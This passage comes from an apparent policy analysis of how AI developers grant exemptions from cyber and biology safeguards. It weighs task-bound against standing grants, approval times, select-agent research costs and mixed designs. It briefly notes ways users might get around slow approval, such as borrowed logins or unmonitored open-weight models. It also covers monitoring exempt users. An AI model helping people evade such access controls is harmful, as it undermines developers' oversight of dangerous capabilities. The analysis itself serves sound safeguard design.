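A determined insider can wait for the grant to begin, and misuse may take only an afternoon of a six-week window that contains 30 working days. For this threat, the number of people who ever get access matters more than the number of hours. If one of the 40 researchers is dishonest and is as likely as the others to join a project, this person's chance of getting access falls to 30% (12 in 40) under project grants. The reduction is smaller if the insider can volunteer for a project.

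If half of the original risk came from random theft and half from a dishonest insider, project grants would leave about 17% of that risk, almost five times as much as the exposure figure implies. The equal split is only an illustration, and a developer that worries mainly about insiders should expect project grants to help less.

Task-bound grants restrain an insider more when the harmful project is long. Someone who needs repeated help over a year would have to keep joining suitable projects or inventing them, and each new application for access gives a reviewer another chance to notice the misuse. A narrow grant also makes it easier for a developer who monitors exempt users to spot prompts unrelated to the approved task.

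Adding up hours of access also ignores how dangerous each hour is. An hour with a model that writes exploits is more useful to an attacker than an hour with one that explains malware, so the method works best for comparing grants of the same kind.

### How long approval takes

The ten-day wait in the example matches Anthropic's published target for offensive testers. Anthropic's targets as of December 2026 were:

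| Application | Target for a decision |
|---|---|
| Defense Access | Two days |
| A managed service or constrained product | About one week |
| Red Team Access | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | None |

Anthropic doesn't publish an average for the longer Red Team waits. Specialized Access takes longer still because the US government takes part in each review. Customers who want a Mythos model through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval.

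Waits have apparently grown for people who do offensive work. In July 2026, when the program had a single level of access, Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* gave a target of two business days for every application. Soon after that single-level program opened, a researcher writing for the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon. One case doesn't show what was typical, but it does show that a developer can sometimes decide within hours.

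A rejection can extend the wait for access well beyond the target. A Red Team applicant whom Anthropic turns down after two weeks can reapply after seven days and may then wait another two weeks, for a total of five weeks. Anthropic gives applicants who qualify for a lower tier that access during the review, so they can, for example, analyze malware while waiting for permission to write exploits.

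Most of these targets are for vetting an organization from scratch, so they probably overstate the wait for a task-bound grant. If the developer already knows the team, it only has to consider the new task. The one-week target for services and products is the closest published comparison, because only approved members can apply and each service or product needs a separate decision. At that speed, the 30 tasks would still mean 150 working days of waiting.

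### What biosecurity rules cost researchers

No developer has published a measurement of how much research is lost while people wait for an AI exemption. The best available comparison is the US select-agent rules for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which Congress tightened after someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001, killing five people.

In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias and colleagues compared published research before and after the tighter rules. They studied papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, leaving out work that the rules wouldn't affect, such as review articles. They then compared the number of papers with US research funding. For a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and isn't a select agent. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the results:

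| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Papers on the unregulated control bacterium also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole increase. After dividing by the control's increase, the cost per paper still rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. At the Ebola figure, a budget that would have produced 100 papers produces about 66.

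Even the adjusted figures may exaggerate the effect of the rules. Funding for select agents rose sharply after 2001, and the research may have changed with it. Morse points out that the study didn't account for the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the expense of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. Universities were also asking scientists to pay more of their salaries from grants, although this should have affected the control too. The number of papers is also a crude measure of output, since a program that spends $50 million on testing a vaccine may publish very little. Morse's objections are sound, although he had some stake in defending the select-agent program. He worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run it, and co-chaired the committee that drafted its original framework.

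The rules didn't shrink the field. The number of papers rose, more institutions took part, and new scientists arrived, although more of them left again than in the control field. Work with foreign partners grew for Ebola but declined for anthrax, and the decline was only in research that didn't use live, dangerous bacteria. Because the rules were about handling those bacteria, this suggests that something else caused the decline or that people avoided more than the law required.

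Select-agent approval is closer to a standing grant, so the study is not evidence against task-bound grants. A laboratory registers, its staff pass a security check, and they can then work for years. The burdens came from other requirements. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40% of select-agent researchers had spent research money on security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules affected their collaborations. Researchers also complained about paperwork and tedious sample counts. Yet in a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they considered the personal security check the most effective part.

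Those answers suggest that scientists will tolerate one serious check more readily than many small ones. They may therefore resist task-bound AI access, which could turn a single application into dozens. However, an AI exemption doesn't need guards or freezers, so it should cost less overall.

Better figures may not exist. *Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies* (2018) reported little or no quantitative data on the indirect effects of such rules, such as scientists leaving the field. Its interviews also covered too few people to show how common each problem was. AI developers could collect much better data by recording when each person applied, how long the decision took and which model the applicant used while waiting.

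### Objections to task-bound grants

Researchers often don't know in advance what access they will need. A malware analyst may open a suspicious file expecting a password thief and find an unfamiliar exploit, so the next step falls outside the approved task. Helton (2026), a security tester who ran into Anthropic's new blocks in April, wrote in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that AI agents greatly speed up a red team's work. If an agent finishes a step in ten minutes, even a one-day wait for approval takes up most of the schedule.

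A grant that lasts for the whole project solves much of this problem if it covers the methods the team may reasonably need, not just the first experiment. The developer can also approve types of task in advance. If 24 of the 30 tasks in the example were pre-approved and could start at once, the waiting would fall from 300 days to 60. For a break-in at two in the morning, the team needs an emergency route that gives immediate access to people the developer has already vetted. To keep this from becoming the normal way to get access, emergency access should last only a few hours, alert a second person and lead to a review the next day.

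Account security can delay access through such a route. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, a user who has lost every way of signing in must wait 48 hours before completing account recovery, and support staff can't bypass the security system. The delay helps protect against thieves who pose as users in urgent need of access. A response team should therefore register spare security keys in advance.

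A separate request for each task also reveals the applicant's plans. A drug company may not want to tell an AI developer which protein it is targeting, and a security-testing firm's requests could amount to a list of clients with weak security. The developer then has to protect that information from thieves and from its own staff. The developer already stores most prompts, which would also reveal these plans, but its staff can't normally read stored business conversations, whereas someone has to read an application.

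The developer could ask for less detail. It needs to know which pathogen a team is studying and which dangerous methods the team will use, but usually not why they expect the drug to work. A university's biosafety committee could hold the full plan and confirm that it has approved the work. This protects the researchers' ideas but makes the developer rely on the committee.

Frequent requests can also lead reviewers to approve them without much thought. If 200 organizations each submitted 30 requests a year, reviewers would receive 24 every working day, which three people could handle at an hour each. With 2,000 organizations, the developer would need 30 reviewers and would be tempted to cut each review to five minutes. People who receive many requests also get tired. In 2022, an attacker with a stolen password repeatedly tried to log in to an Uber contractor's account until the contractor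 accepted one of the confirmation requests.

Pre-approved task types help because they leave human reviewers with fewer and more unusual cases. The developer could also pick a few routine approvals at random and examine them thoroughly. Without some check like this, a task-bound system may generate many records but refuse very few requests.

Slow approval also gives people a reason to request broader access than they need. A team that expects to need three extensions, each with a ten-day wait, can save 30 days by writing "vaccine research" instead of naming one virus. The grant is then task-bound in name only. If an extension takes two hours, the broad wording saves only six hours, and an honest team has little reason to use it. Fast renewal therefore does more to keep grants narrow than strict instructions on the form. The developer could also discourage broad requests by reviewing them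 more slowly or approving them for shorter periods.

Some people will avoid the system if it is too much trouble. Camille Stewart Gloster, whose objections to the June shutdown appeared in Bloomberg Government, warned that blunt restrictions can "push workarounds into less transparent channels". Gloster was talking about nationality rules, but a tester with a deadline could also get around a slow approval by borrowing a colleague's login or using an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The developer would see fewer exempt requests and might wrongly conclude that its risk had fallen.

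### Objections to standing grants

Most of a standing grant's exposure has no benefit. In the example, 338,304 of the 350,400 person-hours fall outside the projects, including nights, holidays and the whole year for 28 people who never needed access. A thief can use stolen access during those hours as easily as during any others. Just-in-time access inside the company can remove most of those hours while the developer's grant stays in place, but only if the company makes the effort to use it.

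With a standing grant, the developer also approves work it hasn't seen. A reviewer who approves a firm for "authorized penetration testing" in January can't know whom the firm will test in November. Monitoring and expiry dates only partly make up for this.

Defenders of standing grants can argue, as with re-vetting, that one careful review is better than 30 hurried ones. This is a good argument when the danger depends on who the user is. It is weaker when a trustworthy user moves between harmless and dangerous work, because a check in January doesn't reveal what the user is doing in June.

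Long-term access also gives the developer a record of each user's normal behavior, which helps it notice a stolen account. A six-week grant provides less history, and a new account has none. The developer can keep some of this advantage by using the same identity for each person across projects, so that their history carries over to new grants.

Standing grants are also better in an emergency. A hospital can't predict when it will be attacked, and having to request access during an attack adds a step that may fail. This argument is strongest for defensive access, where misuse is less harmful and the need is most urgent. It doesn't justify giving a whole security department permanent access to exploit development.

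### Mixed designs

A developer can combine the two designs, giving a broad standing grant for less dangerous requests and a narrow task-bound grant for the rest. In the company of 40, everyone could have standing access for malware analysis and incident response, and the three project teams could get exploit development for six weeks each. Exposure from exploit development would stay at 12,096 person-hours. Waiting would total 40 days, ten for the standing grant and 30 for the project grants, but the teams could do the defensive part of their work during those 30 days.

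The select-agent rules moved partway in this direction. From 2005, the government applied the same controls to every listed agent, although some were much less suitable as weapons than others. In 2009, an advisory board recommended that the government shorten the list or divide it by risk, and a 2010 executive order created a stricter category called Tier 1. A federal panel chose 13 agents for it, according to Morse. People who work with Tier 1 agents undergo an additional assessment before they start and more assessments afterward, and they need specific approval to enter the laboratory outside business hours.

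The government added the Tier 1 controls partly because investigators had concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from a federal laboratory, and an ordinary list of approved people does little to stop an attacker who is on it. The Tier 1 rules still don't tie access to a single experiment, so they are a better precedent for dividing work by risk than for task-bound grants.

Anthropic's cyber program also divides work by risk, but none of its grants are task-bound. The reported biology program comes closer to a full mixed design because it ties only its high-risk grants to projects. Anthropic could do something similar in cybersecurity by keeping Defense Access as it is and granting Red Team Access separately for each authorized test.

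Penetration tests suit task-bound grants unusually well, because the contract normally names the client, the systems and the dates. A firm that had already passed vetting could register those details and get access automatically when the test began. The developer would check a sample of clients afterward and cut off access on the final day. This would avoid most of the wait for approval, and the developer would know which targets were legitimate. But the register would be valuable to criminals, so the developer would have to guard it or let the firm hold it and show entries on request.

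A mixed design works only if the broad grant doesn't already provide most of the dangerous help. OpenAI's August test suggests that software can enforce such a boundary in cybersecurity, since the model still refused almost all of the advanced requests under Daybreak Blue. The boundary may be harder to draw in biology, where ordinary lab methods are often the same for a harmless virus and a dangerous one. The boundary also has to match the way people work. If a team needs the high-risk grant for nine tasks out of ten, it will fill in the extra forms and keep that grant open all the time, which makes it a standing grant in practice.

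The right choice depends on the danger of the work, how well people can plan it and how quickly someone can approve it:

| Work | Most suitable design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malware analysis and daily monitoring | Standing grant | The work is constant and the added danger fairly low |
| Response to a break-in | Standing defensive grant with an emergency route to more | Nobody can schedule the attack |
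| Penetration test for a client | Grant for each test, opened automatically | The contract already sets the targets and dates |
| Routine vaccine research | Yearly grant for a named team | The work continues for years and changes slowly |
| Experiments with a potential pandemic virus | Project grant with human review | The possible harm justifies some waiting |
| Test of a live power grid | Grant for each test with human review | A mistake could cause a blackout, and the operator has to plan the test anyway |

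If developers keep unblocking harmless work in their public models, as Anthropic did with elementary biology in August, they will have fewer access requests to review and more time for each, which will make it easier to decide how broad a grant should be. But until approval takes hours instead of weeks, grants narrower than a whole project will probably be impractical for most high-risk research.
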